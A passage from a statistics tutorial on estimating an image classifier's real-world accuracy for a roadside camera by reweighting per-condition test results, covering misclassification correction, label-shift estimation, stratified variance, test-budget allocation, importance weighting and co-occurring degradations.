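If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 flags 11.8% of images as dark, the true share of dark images is (0.118 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.08. In 1,000 images, the detector flags 72 of the 80 dark ones and 46 of the 920 others. About 39% of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it makes few mistakes on either kind of image.

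The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a recent account of its use and limits. If the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. Such a detector flags dark and light images equally often, so its flags provide no information about the dark share. If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative answer, which researchers often set to zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Before doing so, the tester should find out why the answer is negative, because Edwards and colleagues note that an impossible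 result can mean that the error rates don't apply to the data.

The error rates are themselves estimates, which Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, complain that users of the correction tend to ignore. If the tester measures the sensitivity on $m$ dark images and the false-positive rate on $r$ others, and then runs the detector on $n$ field images, the variance is approximately

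$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})\,w^2}{m}+\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})(1-w)^2}{r}\right].$$

With 10,000 field images and 100 labelled images of each kind, the standard error of the 8% is 2.4 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so labelling 1,000 light images instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, while running the detector on ten times as many field images hardly changes it. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%), and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 points, mostly because the validation study had only 32 people without HIV.

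These formulas treat images as independent, and an interval of two standard errors on either side can be unreliable when shares are small. A bootstrap is safer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recomputes its corrected shares 10,000 times, each time with a new random draw of whole papers and new error rates. The tester can do the same with whole days in place of papers.

The correction is of little use for very rare conditions. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counts pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, concludes that the corrected count becomes meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand unless the classifier makes almost no false positives. If fog appears in 0.1% of images and the detector's false-positive rate is 1.0%, but the tester estimates that rate at 0.9%, her corrected share will be about twice the true share. *Counting the Uncounted* avoids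 this problem by applying the correction only to reports that an earlier search had selected, where positives are far more common. Similarly, the tester could run her fog detector only on hours when the weather station reports poor visibility, and check a random sample of the other hours by hand.

She also has to measure the error rates in the same unit as the flagged share. A detector that notices 90% of rain showers may flag only half of the rainy images. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about a language model that checks the work of automated agents, had this problem, so it could treat its corrected figures only as rough orders of magnitude. The checker flagged nothing in the paper's main batch, and no correction can recover the true share when nothing is flagged.

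### Several conditions at once

If the detector chooses among several conditions, the tester needs to know how often it mistakes each one for each of the others. In this invented table, every column shows what happens to the images of one true condition:

| Detector's label | Clean | Low light | Motion blur | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Low light | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
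| Motion blur | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Rain | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Call this matrix $C$. If $w$ is the list of true shares and $q$ the list of labelled shares, then

$$q = C\,w, \qquad w = C^{-1}q .$$

At the day site, the detector labels 74.68% of images as clean, 11.80% as low light, 5.24% as motion blur and 8.28% as rain. Solving the four equations recovers the true weights of 80%, 8%, 4% and 8%.

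Lipton, Wang and Smola developed this method for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), to estimate how common each class of object or disease is in new, unlabelled data. The tester can use image conditions instead of classes. The detector may be inaccurate, but it must respond to each condition in the field as it did in the validation images. Every condition that occurs must also have a column in the matrix, and the matrix must be invertible.

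The estimate is unstable when two columns are nearly the same. Suppose a detector that separates motion blur from defocus labels 55% of motion-blurred images and 45% of defocused ones "motion blur". If it gives that label to a fraction $q$ of the blurred images in deployment, the true share of motion blur among them is $(q-0.45)/0.10$, so an error of one percentage point in $q$ changes the estimate by ten points. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows with one over the square of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint frequencies, which is close to zero when two columns are nearly the same. If the detector can't tell two conditions apart at all, the method fails.

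The tester can also look for the weights that bring the two sides of the equation as close together as possible, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes. She can require the weights to be positive and add up to one. This rules out absurd answers, but it can't supply information missing from the detector's output. She'd do better to count the blurred images as one group, then use another source of information to split them, such as exposure time for motion blur.

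### Error rates on simulated images

Measuring the detector's error rates on simulated images can bias the correction if those rates differ on field images. Testers may still do it because they already have thousands of simulated images and know the condition of each one. For example, if the low-light detector has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 on simulated images, and it flags 11.8% of the field images when 8.0% are actually low-light, the correction gives 11.1%. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) adds a separate term to the matrix equation for this kind of mismatch, and the term doesn't shrink as the number of images grows.

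Simulated degradations are likely to differ from real ones. *Blind Quality Assessment for in-the-Wild Images via Hierarchical Feature Fusion* (2021) reports that simulated distortions are more regular than real ones, usually affect the whole image evenly, and are applied to good photographs. *Towards a Universal Image Degradation Model via Content-Degradation Disentanglement* (2025) notes that real rain is uneven and hard to capture with a simple statistical model. Adding more simulated data may not help. *Bridging the Synthetic-to-Authentic Gap* (2024) studied models that rate image quality and found that training on a larger set of synthetic distortions sometimes made them worse at rating images with real distortions.

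*A-BDD* (2024) introduces a set of road images with simulated weather and tests them with a weather classifier trained on real images. The classifier labelled 99% of the images in the best A-BDD fog set as fog, but at most 43% of those in any fog set made with Albumentations, a common image library. It classified 46% of the A-BDD images with the lightest rain as fog, and only about 10% as rain. A tester measuring this classifier's sensitivity to fog could therefore get 0.99 with one simulator and no more than 0.43 with another, and neither figure would necessarily hold on real roads.

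Severity can cause the same problem even when the images are real. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) mentions spectrum bias, which can make a medical test seem more sensitive than it is and the disease seem rarer. Similarly, rain would seem rarer than it is if the tester measured a rain detector's sensitivity on downpours but most of the site's rain was drizzle. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.90 on downpours but 0.60 on the site's actual rain, and the false-positive rate is 0.02. If rain's true share is 8%, a tester who corrects for the detector's errors using the downpour sensitivity would estimate it as 5.3%.

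To solve this, the tester can have people check random samples of the flagged and unflagged images from the site. If 61% of the flagged images and 0.9% of the unflagged ones are dark, the low-light share is 0.118 × 0.61 + 0.882 × 0.009, which is again 8%. This calculation doesn't use the detector's sensitivity. But she can't reuse the 61% at a darker site, because it would change there even if the detector behaved identically.

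### Biased logs, other seasons and other sites

The images a camera stores are often not representative of the images it takes. Zhao warns that deployment records are incomplete and that recorded feedback may be selective. Suppose that the camera keeps an image mainly when the model's confidence is low, and therefore stores 40% of dark images but only 10% of the others. Of 1,000 images taken at the day site, 80 would be dark, and the camera would store 32 of those and 92 of the others. Dark images would then make up 26% of the log instead of the true 8%, and the town would pick model B by mistake.

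If the tester knows the storage rates, she can divide the stored counts by them. This gives 32/0.4 = 80 and 92/0.1 = 920, which restores the 8%. Edwards and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment for people who refused the HIV test, giving more weight to participants who resembled them. Weighting cannot replace images that had no chance of reaching the log, such as those missed when storms cut the camera's power. The simplest solution is to have the camera store a small random sample of all the images it takes.

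How often each condition occurs also depends on the time of year. If the low-light share is 2% in the summer half of the year and 14% in the winter half, with equal numbers of images, a log from June alone gives low light a quarter of its correct weight. A full year of images would cover every season, but that year's weather may be unusual. The tester can instead collect images for a few months and measure how they relate to weather and daylight records, for example what share of images look rainy when the weather station reports rain. The tester can then apply that relationship to ten years of records.

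The relationship estimated at an old site can be applied in the same way to a new site's weather, daylight and traffic counts. It may not hold there, since a lamp-lit street and an unlit road produce different images at the same hour. The detector's error rates may also differ between the sites, and Edwards and colleagues advise using separate rates for groups in which they differ.

### When there is only expert judgement

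Before anyone installs the camera, the tester may have to estimate how often each condition occurs from only the opinions of a traffic engineer and a few residents. Some benchmarks assume a distribution. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, draws severity from a bell curve over five levels, so moderate degradations are the most common. That's reasonable for a benchmark, but nobody has checked it against measurements from a road, where light rain may well be more common than moderate rain.

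Asking people for a range is more honest than asking for a single number. The tester can ask each person separately how many of 1,000 images they expect to be dark, and what numbers would seem surprisingly low and surprisingly high. Asking them a question with a known answer, such as the number of rainy days last year, gives some idea of how far to trust their estimates. An online calculator from Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, can turn an expert's most likely value and a 5% or 95% limit into a probability distribution. Ausvet uses it for the error rates of medical tests, but it works for any proportion. A distribution specifies which values within the range are more likely, which an expert may not know. Zhao and colleagues mention imprecise probabilities as an alternative when knowledge is vague, and a plain range is a simple version of these.

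Suppose the experts estimate that 5% to 25% of images at the day site have low light, 2% to 8% have motion blur, 5% to 12% have rain, and the rest are clean. Model A's accuracy ranges from 0.864, when all three degradations are at their upper limits, to 0.930, when they're all at their lower limits. Model B's accuracy ranges from 0.875 to 0.909.

These two ranges overlap, but both models would face the same images, so the tester should compare them under the same weights to see whether the choice of model is in doubt. At one extreme model A leads by about 0.020, and at the other model B leads by 0.011, so the experts' ranges leave open which model is better. Narrowing the range for rain or blur would hardly help. But if the experts could agree that at most 15% of the images will be dark, model A would lead everywhere in the range, if only by 0.002 at the worst point. A daylight table and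 a count of evening traffic might be enough to get that agreement.

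## Computing the estimate and its margin of error

The tester multiplies the measured accuracy for each condition by that condition's weight and adds the results to get the estimate. For model A at the day site, the estimate is 0.916. Repeating the test with other images would give a slightly different estimate, and the standard error describes how much such estimates typically vary.

Survey statisticians call this a stratified estimate, because it combines separate samples from separate groups, or strata. Each condition is a stratum. Under condition $k$ the model labels an image correctly with probability $a_k$, so a single result has variance $a_k(1-a_k)$, and the average of $n_k$ independent results has variance $a_k(1-a_k)/n_k$. Multiplying that average by $w_k$ multiplies its variance by $w_k^2$. The variances of independent quantities add up, so

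$$\text{Var}(\hat A) = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}.$$

The tester doesn't know the true accuracies and puts in the measured ones. With 500 images per condition, and different photographs for each condition, model A's figures at the day site are:

| Condition | Standard error of the condition accuracy | Multiplied by the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0097 | 0.0078 |
| Low light | 0.0205 | 0.0016 |
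| Motion blur | 0.0179 | 0.0007 |
| Rain | 0.0160 | 0.0013 |

Squaring the last column, adding the squares and taking the root gives a standard error of 0.0081. Clean images account for 93% of the variance because their weight is so large, even though the model rarely fails on them. Testing more dark images would measure accuracy on those images more precisely but would hardly make the overall estimate more precise.

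### Reusing the same base images

In practice she'll probably take one set of 500 labelled photographs and make a dark, a blurred and a rainy copy of each. The errors in the four accuracy estimates then won't be independent. A cyclist half hidden behind a van is hard to recognise in any weather, and if the set contains too many such photographs, all four estimates will be too low.

The standard error can't exceed 0.0114, the sum of the last column, which it would equal if the four errors were perfectly correlated. They can't be, because the model would have to fail on exactly the same photographs under every condition, and it fails on 5% of the clean images but 30% of the dark ones. The largest possible standard error is 0.0098, which occurs if every photograph the model gets wrong under an easy condition is also wrong under all the harder ones.

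To find the actual value, the tester can resample by base image. She makes a table with one row per photograph and one column per condition, recording whether the model was right. She then draws 500 rows at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate from them. After several thousand such draws, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error. Because each row stays whole, the draws preserve the link between conditions. For accuracy there's a shortcut: give each photograph a score equal to the sum of the weights of the conditions in which the model was right, and divide the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt{500}$. A photograph that the model gets right when clean or rainy, but wrong when dark or blurred, scores 0.88. (If several photographs come from one video, she has to draw whole videos.)

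So 500 photographs reused in all four conditions are less informative than 2,000 different ones. But labelled photographs are often scarce, and degraded copies take almost no effort to make. If she has 2,000 labelled photographs, she can put them all through every condition, which gives a standard error of at most 0.0049. Any way of dividing them among the four conditions would give a larger standard error.

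The choice between models depends on the difference between their two estimates, which is 0.0144 at the day site. With separate test images for each model, the standard error of this difference would be 0.0128, and chance could easily explain model A's lead. Testing both models on the same images reduces the standard error, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose that only A is right on 4% of clean images and only B on 1%, and that the models disagree on 9% to 20% of images under the other conditions. With a different set of 500 images for each condition, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.0082. Model A's lead is then 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of two.

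### Adding the uncertainty of the weights

The weights are estimates too. Suppose they come from $N$ independent images in the camera's log that people have sorted into conditions without mistakes. Each logged image contributes the accuracy of its condition to the sum, so the error from the weights depends on how much the condition accuracies differ from one another:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{weights}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_k w_k a_k^2 - A^2\Big).$$

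If the model were equally accurate under all conditions, errors in the weights would not affect the estimate. For model A at the day site, the bracketed term is 0.0055, and with 200 logged images the standard error from the weights is 0.0053. The standard error from the test images is 0.0081. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined standard error of 0.0097. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 0.897 to 0.935.

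That interval accounts only for sampling error in the test set and the log. If the tester used a detector instead of people, she also has to include the uncertainty in the detector's error rates. If her logged images come in bursts, she should resample whole days rather than individual images.

### Dividing a test budget

Reusing the same test images for every condition isn't always practical. Rendering fog in 3D may be slow, a person may have to check that each degraded image still shows something recognisable, or the tester may want real photographs of rain. She then has to decide how many images to use for each condition.

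The best division follows from the variance formula. An extra image should go wherever it reduces the variance most, and the total is as precise as possible when moving an image from one condition to another no longer helps. This happens when

$$n_k \propto w_k\sqrt{a_k(1-a_k)},$$

a rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. If an image of condition $k$ costs $c_k$, the right-hand side is divided by $\sqrt{c_k}$, so images that cost four times as much get half the share. For 2,000 equally expensive images at the day site, the possibilities compare as follows:

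| Division | Clean | Low light | Motion blur | Rain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.0081 |
| By weight | 1,600 | 160 | 80 | 160 | 0.0060 |
| Neyman | 1,364 | 287 | 125 | 224 | 0.0057 |
| Neyman, at least 250 each | 1,239 | 261 | 250 | 250 | 0.0058 |

An equal division would need about 4,000 images to match the precision of Neyman's division with 2,000. Most of this gain comes from dividing the images in proportion to the weights, which requires no knowledge of the accuracies. The minimum of 250 images per group barely reduces the precision of the average, and it halves the variance of the estimated accuracy under motion blur. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) recommends such minimums because a division chosen only for the average can leave a small but important group nearly untested. A division made for one site can also be bad for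 another. At the night site, the day site's Neyman division gives a standard error of 0.0128, compared with 0.0102 for equal shares. If one test has to serve both sites, equal shares are a reasonable compromise.

Neyman's rule requires the accuracies the test is supposed to measure, and estimates of them from a small trial can mislead. If the model gets all 20 trial images of a condition right, the estimated variance is zero and the rule assigns no further images to that condition, though a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would produce that result 12% of the time. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on a range of image classification tasks, using confidence scores to group the images by how likely the model was to be right. Dividing the labelling budget in proportion to group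 size required up to ten times fewer labels than purely random sampling, though it gained nothing on one dataset. Neyman's rule sometimes did worse than random sampling because it relied on misjudged variances. It became dependable once they took the confidence scores from a stronger model and calibrated them on labelled images. The tester could use the same grouping within a condition, for example by splitting the clean images into easy and doubtful ones.

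Morikawa and colleagues propose learning the variances during the test. After a few images per group, their method keeps a range of plausible variances for each group, draws one value from each range, and takes the next image from the group with the largest improvement predicted by these values. A group with few images has a wide range, so the method occasionally draws a high value for it and tests another of its images. In a simulated test with five groups and right-or-wrong results, the method's mean squared error was at most 1.14 times that of the ideal division. Dividing the images equally gave 1.36 to 1.49 times the ideal error, and always following the current best guess gave 4.7 to 79 times. With four conditions and known weights, I doubt that the method is worth the added complexity. Dividing the images by weight, with a minimum per condition, is nearly as good and needs no trial.

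### Importance weighting

The stratified sum is a special case of a more general method. Let $p_s(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ in the test set (the source) and $p_t(x)$ its density in deployment (the target). Importance weighting multiplies the result for each test image $i$ by its density ratio, $r_i = p_t(x_i)/p_s(x_i)$, and averages over all $n$ images:

$$\hat A = \frac{r_1c_1 + r_2c_2 + \dots + r_nc_n}{n},$$

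where $c_i$ is 1 if the model labelled image $i$ correctly and 0 if it didn't. When the only difference between the two sets is the mix of conditions, the ratio is a condition's weight divided by its share of the test set. With 500 images each, it is 3.2 for clean images, 0.32 for dark and for rainy ones, and 0.16 for blurred ones. Model A's 475, 350, 425 and 400 correct answers then give (3.2 × 475 + 0.32 × 350 + 0.32 × 425 + 0.16 × 400)/2,000, which is 0.916 again.

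Every kind of image that occurs in deployment must also have a chance of occurring in the test set (the support requirement). If the test set contains no foggy images, there are no results for fog to multiply by a ratio, and the calculation still produces an estimate, but one that ignores fog. Test images of a kind that never occurs in deployment get a ratio of zero, so including them only wastes effort.

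Reweighting also changes the statistical significance of the results, as Wiesbrock notes. The effective sample size puts a number on the loss of precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

At the day site, the 2,000 equally divided images have an effective size of about 764. At the night site, where the mix is closer to equal shares, it is about 1,333. The effective-size formula assumes that all results are equally variable. Here the images with large ratios are clean ones, on which the model's results vary less, so the 2,000 images give the same precision as about 1,170 drawn at random from the day site. The effective size is a useful warning sign, but the variance formula gives the actual precision.

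Recent work mostly addresses the problem of a few very large ratios. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that an unbiased estimate of performance on the target generally needs the ratios, but that ratios that vary widely or have no upper limit make the estimate unreliable in limited samples. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, raise the ratios to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the shift and 1 corrects for it fully, and average the resulting models. They use this method to fit prediction models, and it works poorly for the town's problem. With a power of one half, model A's standard error at the day site would fall from 0.0081 to 0.0072, but the estimate would drop from 0.916 to 0.872. A tester with only a few known conditions should use the full ratios and buy more images if she needs more precision.

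Other researchers obtain the weights differently. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), which deals with predictions for places on a map, chooses weights that make the test set match a few known totals for the deployment area, which avoids estimating a full density. A tester who knew only the total share of dark images and the total share of wet ones could do something similar. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) applies the weighted accuracy to sound recordings when only an unrepresentative part of them is labelled, and uses the rest to work out the weights.

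### Why pixel ratios fail, and what Mandoline does

Estimating the density ratio directly from test and field images, without using the conditions, is impractical. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and no realistic collection of images is large enough to show how probable one particular combination is. Irrelevant differences between the test and field images can also distort the estimate. Suppose a church tower stands behind the road in every field image and in none of the test images. The two sets then have no image in common, so every test image has a ratio of zero and the estimated accuracy is zero, although the tower has no effect on whether the model recognises a cyclist.

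Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, compute the ratio from a handful of properties that the user considers important. The user writes slicing functions, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether it is dark. The method needs labelled images from the source and unlabelled ones from the target, and it assumes that the right label for a given image is the same in both. Chen and colleagues divide the properties of an image into four kinds:

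- $g$: properties that affect the task, change in frequency between source and target, and are known to the user, such as darkness and rain
- $h$: properties that also matter and change, but that the user has overlooked, perhaps a dirty lens
- $a$: properties that change but don't matter, such as the church tower
- $b$: properties whose distribution doesn't change between source and target

They prove that weighting by $g$ and $h$ together gives the correct performance on the target. The tester can therefore ignore $a$ and $b$, which cause most of the trouble with pixels. She can't weight by $h$ because she doesn't know about it, so some bias remains whenever $h$ matters.

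For one slicing function without errors, the ratio is simply the share of dark images in the target divided by their share in the source. With ten functions there are 1,024 combinations of answers, and most would contain too few images to count. Mandoline therefore assumes a simple form for the ratio,

$$\hat w(g) \propto \exp\big(\delta^\top \phi(g)\big),$$

where $\phi(g)$ lists the answers and the products of those pairs of answers that the user believes to be linked. The software picks the numbers $\delta$ that bring the reweighted source as close as possible to the target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. It uses half of the labelled images to find $\delta$ and the other half to compute the performance.

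Slicing functions make mistakes, just like the detectors that measure weights. For each function, the user can supply two small tables, one for the source and one for the target. Each table gives the probability that an image really has the property, given the function's answer. The software then averages over the possible true answers instead of assuming the function is right. The two tables need to differ because, as with the low-light detector, the proportion of flagged images that truly have the property depends on how common the property is at the site.

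Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error with three parts. The first measures how differently the overlooked properties $h$ are distributed in source and target among images with the same $g$. The second comes from errors in the correction tables. Both are biases, and more images don't reduce them. The third is random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled images and grows in proportion to the largest ratio. Adding slicing functions may reduce the bias from $h$, but it also risks larger ratios and therefore more variance.

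Their image experiment uses CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, and two networks that classify each face as male or female. Chen and colleagues arranged the data so that 1% of the source photographs were blurry but 30% of the target ones. The larger network, ResNet-50, was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% on the source to 95.6% on the target. With CelebA's own "blurry" label as the only slicing function, the average errors of the estimates, in percentage points, were:

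| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| Classifier-based ratios | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Least-squares ratios (uLSIF) | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The three methods in the middle estimate the ratio from image features, and two of them did no better than no correction. This supports the case for weighting by conditions, but the experiment was about as favourable to that approach as possible. Only blur changed, the researchers arranged the change themselves, and every photograph was labelled for it. In this setting Mandoline performs the same calculation as the town's tester, 0.70 × 97.5 + 0.30 × 91 = 95.6. Each blurry source photograph has about 42 times the weight of a sharp one, so the effective sample size is only about 11% of the source set.

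The results on text were more mixed. The classifier-based ratios came within 0.03 points of the true accuracy for online comments that mention different groups of people, and Mandoline came within 0.12. In a harder test, where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, Mandoline was off by 16.9 points with a single slicing function and by 5.9 with several. The error fell to 0.6 only when Chen and colleagues added the classifier-based ratio as a further slice. The estimate's quality seems to depend mostly on whether someone has identified the right properties.

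Wiesbrock proposes subdividing the groups until the model's failure rate is about the same for all samples from any one group. He concedes that a tester can hardly ever do this systematically.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao and colleagues try to avoid choosing properties by dividing up the input space itself. Their reliability model arrives at its weighted sum of cell error rates in four steps:

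1. Cut the input space into cells that are smaller than the distance between the closest inputs with different labels, so that each cell should have a single correct label.
2. Fit a smooth density to operational data and read off each cell's share of the operational profile.
3. Draw random points in each cell and record how often the model gets them wrong.
4. Compute the weighted sum and combine the variances into an upper bound.

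In step 3, a cell with data takes its label from the data. For an empty cell, the label the model gives most often counts as correct. A cell with contradictory labels gets an error rate of 100%.

In their example of points in a square, Zhao and colleagues estimate an error of 0.49%. The estimate would be 0.30% if all cells counted equally, but the operational profile puts many points near the boundary between the classes, where the model fails most. The model's error on ordinary test points was 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If so, the test error and the weighted estimate should measure the same thing. They interpret the gap as a sign that the model is robust, but the voting rule could also explain part of it, because a model that is consistently wrong in an empty cell is counted as always right there.

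Zhao and colleagues' variance formula treats the cell shares as independent of each other and of the error rates. The shares can't be independent of each other because they add up to one, so if one is too high, another must be too low. At the day site with 200 logged images, assuming the shares are independent would give an error from the shares of 0.036 when computed with accuracies and 0.007 when computed with error rates. The correct figure is 0.0053 either way. They admit that the assumption is hard to justify and suggest that Bayesian methods might remove it.

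Images are a bigger problem because they have many dimensions, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two dimensions already need 62,500 cells. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells, and tested only the cells with the largest shares. The estimated error for MNIST was 3.7%, compared with 10.7% with equal weights. For CIFAR-10 it was 23.4%, compared with 23.8%, so weighting by the profile made almost no difference.

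A longer version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), places a small region of pixel changes around each collected image and tests a random selection of these regions. It applies the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects in a tank, and to a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. The estimates settle as more regions are tested, which shows that the calculation is stable but not that it predicts failures on later missions. For the robot, training the model to resist small pixel changes lowered its average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and a loss of that size can cancel the gain in reliability.

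The cells are the wrong shape for the town's purpose. They contain tiny, evenly distributed pixel changes around a known image, while nightfall changes nearly every pixel by a large amount and moves the image into a distant cell. The tester's conditions follow the changes that the camera will undergo.

### Metrics that aren't simple averages

Accuracy is easy to combine because every image contributes one result, right or wrong. If the town replaced its classifier with a detector that draws a box around each road user, the usual metric would be mean average precision (mAP). The detector assigns a confidence to every box. Lowering the confidence required to keep a box raises recall (the share of real objects found) but tends to reduce precision (the share of boxes that are right). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

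The curve depends on how boxes from all images rank against each other by confidence, and separate results for each condition don't include that ranking. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of clean and dark images, with 100 cyclists in each group. In the clean images, the detector finds all 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and reports no false ones. In the dark images, it finds all 100 with a confidence of 0.9 but also reports 100 false ones with a confidence of 0.8. Within each group, every real cyclist ranks above every false one, so both average precisions are 1.0, and so is their mean. When the groups are combined, the false cyclists rank above the real ones from the clean images, and the average precision is 0.83 under the usual interpolation.

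The tester therefore has to weight the counts and compute the metric afterwards. For each class and each threshold $t$, let $TP_k$ and $FP_k$ be the average numbers of right and wrong boxes per image under condition $k$, and $G_k$ the average number of real objects. Then

$$P(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,TP_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,[TP_k(t)+FP_k(t)]}, \qquad R(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,TP_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,G_k}.$$

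She takes the area under this weighted curve for each class and averages over the classes at the end.

Mean IoU, the usual metric for models that assign a class to every pixel, needs the same treatment. For cyclists, IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pixels that are cyclist in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that are cyclist in at least one. If clean images average 900 pixels in the intersection and 1,000 in the union, their IoU is 0.90. If dark images average 20 and 100, theirs is 0.20. With equal weights, the average of the two IoUs is 0.55, but the IoU over all the pixels is 920/1,100, or 0.84. The tester should weight the intersections and the unions separately and then divide. Some benchmarks instead compute an IoU for each image and average over images. That average can be weighted like accuracy, but it measures something different, because an image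 with one distant cyclist counts as much as an image full of them.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) follows the same order for classifiers in general. It first reweights the labelled examples to represent the unlabelled target data, then applies the metric to the weighted data. It also uses predicted labels for the unlabelled examples to make the result more precise, and corrects for errors in those predictions.

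The variance formula for accuracy doesn't apply to such ratios and areas, but resampling by base image still works. For each resample, the tester draws photographs, keeping each one together with all its degraded copies and all the boxes in them, and recomputes the entire metric from the weighted counts.

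## Degradations that occur together

At dusk the roadside camera's longer exposure and higher gain make its images smeared and noisy. If the camera also opens its aperture wider, near or far objects go out of focus. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2026) points out that smear, noise and poor focus can all appear in one image, and that correcting one may produce another. For example, if the town limits the exposure to 1/500 of a second instead of 1/125, a passing car's smear shrinks to a quarter of its length, but the camera has to quadruple the gain to keep the same brightness, which makes the image noisier.

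Many of the blurred images at the night site are therefore probably dark as well, and none of the tester's four conditions covers images with both degradations. The tester may need a fifth condition, depending on how often blur and darkness occur together and how the combination affects the model. This frequency and this effect are easy to confuse because people call both of them "correlation".

### Coincidence and interaction

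To keep the sums short, leave out rain. Let $p_L$ be the share of images that are dark, blurred or not, and $p_B$ the share that are blurred, dark or not. These are marginal frequencies, and they can overlap, unlike deployment weights. Let $c$ be the share of images that are both. Then $p_L-c$ of the images are only dark, $p_B-c$ are only blurred, and $1-p_L-p_B+c$ are clean. Putting these four weights into the usual sum and collecting terms gives

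$$A = a_0 - p_L(a_0-a_L) - p_B(a_0-a_B) + c\,I, \qquad I = a_{LB} - (a_L + a_B - a_0),$$

where $a_0$, $a_L$, $a_B$ and $a_{LB}$ are the accuracies on clean, dark, blurred, and dark and blurred images. The bracket in the second formula is the accuracy that adding the two separate losses predicts. The interaction $I$ is the difference between the real joint accuracy and that prediction. So if the marginal frequencies stay fixed and the degradations coincide more often, accuracy changes by the extra coincidence times the interaction.

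Model A's accuracy of 0.95 on clean images falls by 0.25 in low light and by 0.15 under motion blur, so adding the losses predicts 0.55 for images with both. If the tester measures 0.35, the interaction is −0.20, the difference between the measured and predicted accuracy. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of images with both degradations then lowers overall accuracy by 0.02, provided the total frequency of each degradation stays the same. If the interaction were zero, the tester wouldn't need to know how often the degradations coincide. She also wouldn't need to test them together if they never occurred in the same image.

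At the day site, 8% of images are dark and 4% are blurred. Accuracy is 0.924 if no image is both, and 0.916 if every blurred image is also dark. The difference is about as large as the standard error from 500 test images per condition, so the tester could reasonably ignore it when she reports the accuracy. The overlap can matter a little more when she chooses between models. If model B's accuracy on dark, blurred images is 0.62, rather than the 0.70 predicted by adding the separate losses from darkness and blur, the share of dark images at which the models tie falls from about 22% with no overlap to 18% when every blurred image is dark.

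The night site is a different matter. The original weights there gave low light 0.45 and motion blur only 0.05. But if the people who sorted the images gave each one a single label, a dark, blurred image probably went under "low light". Suppose that 25% of all images were like that. Then 45% are dark and 30% are blurred, and the possibilities for model A are:

| Coincidence of darkness and blur | Share of images with both | Accuracy |
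|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.793 |
| Independent | 0.135 | 0.766 |
| As supposed | 0.25 | 0.743 |
| As often as possible | 0.30 | 0.733 |

If the tester had used the single labels and counted rainy images as clean, she would have calculated an accuracy of 0.830. This is even higher than the figure in the first row, because she would have treated a quarter of all images as only dark and given them an accuracy of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.35.

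### How far the coincidence can vary

Often the tester knows only the two marginal frequencies, say from separate counts. They still limit the coincidence. It can't exceed the share of the rarer degradation, and if the two shares add up to more than one, the excess must overlap:

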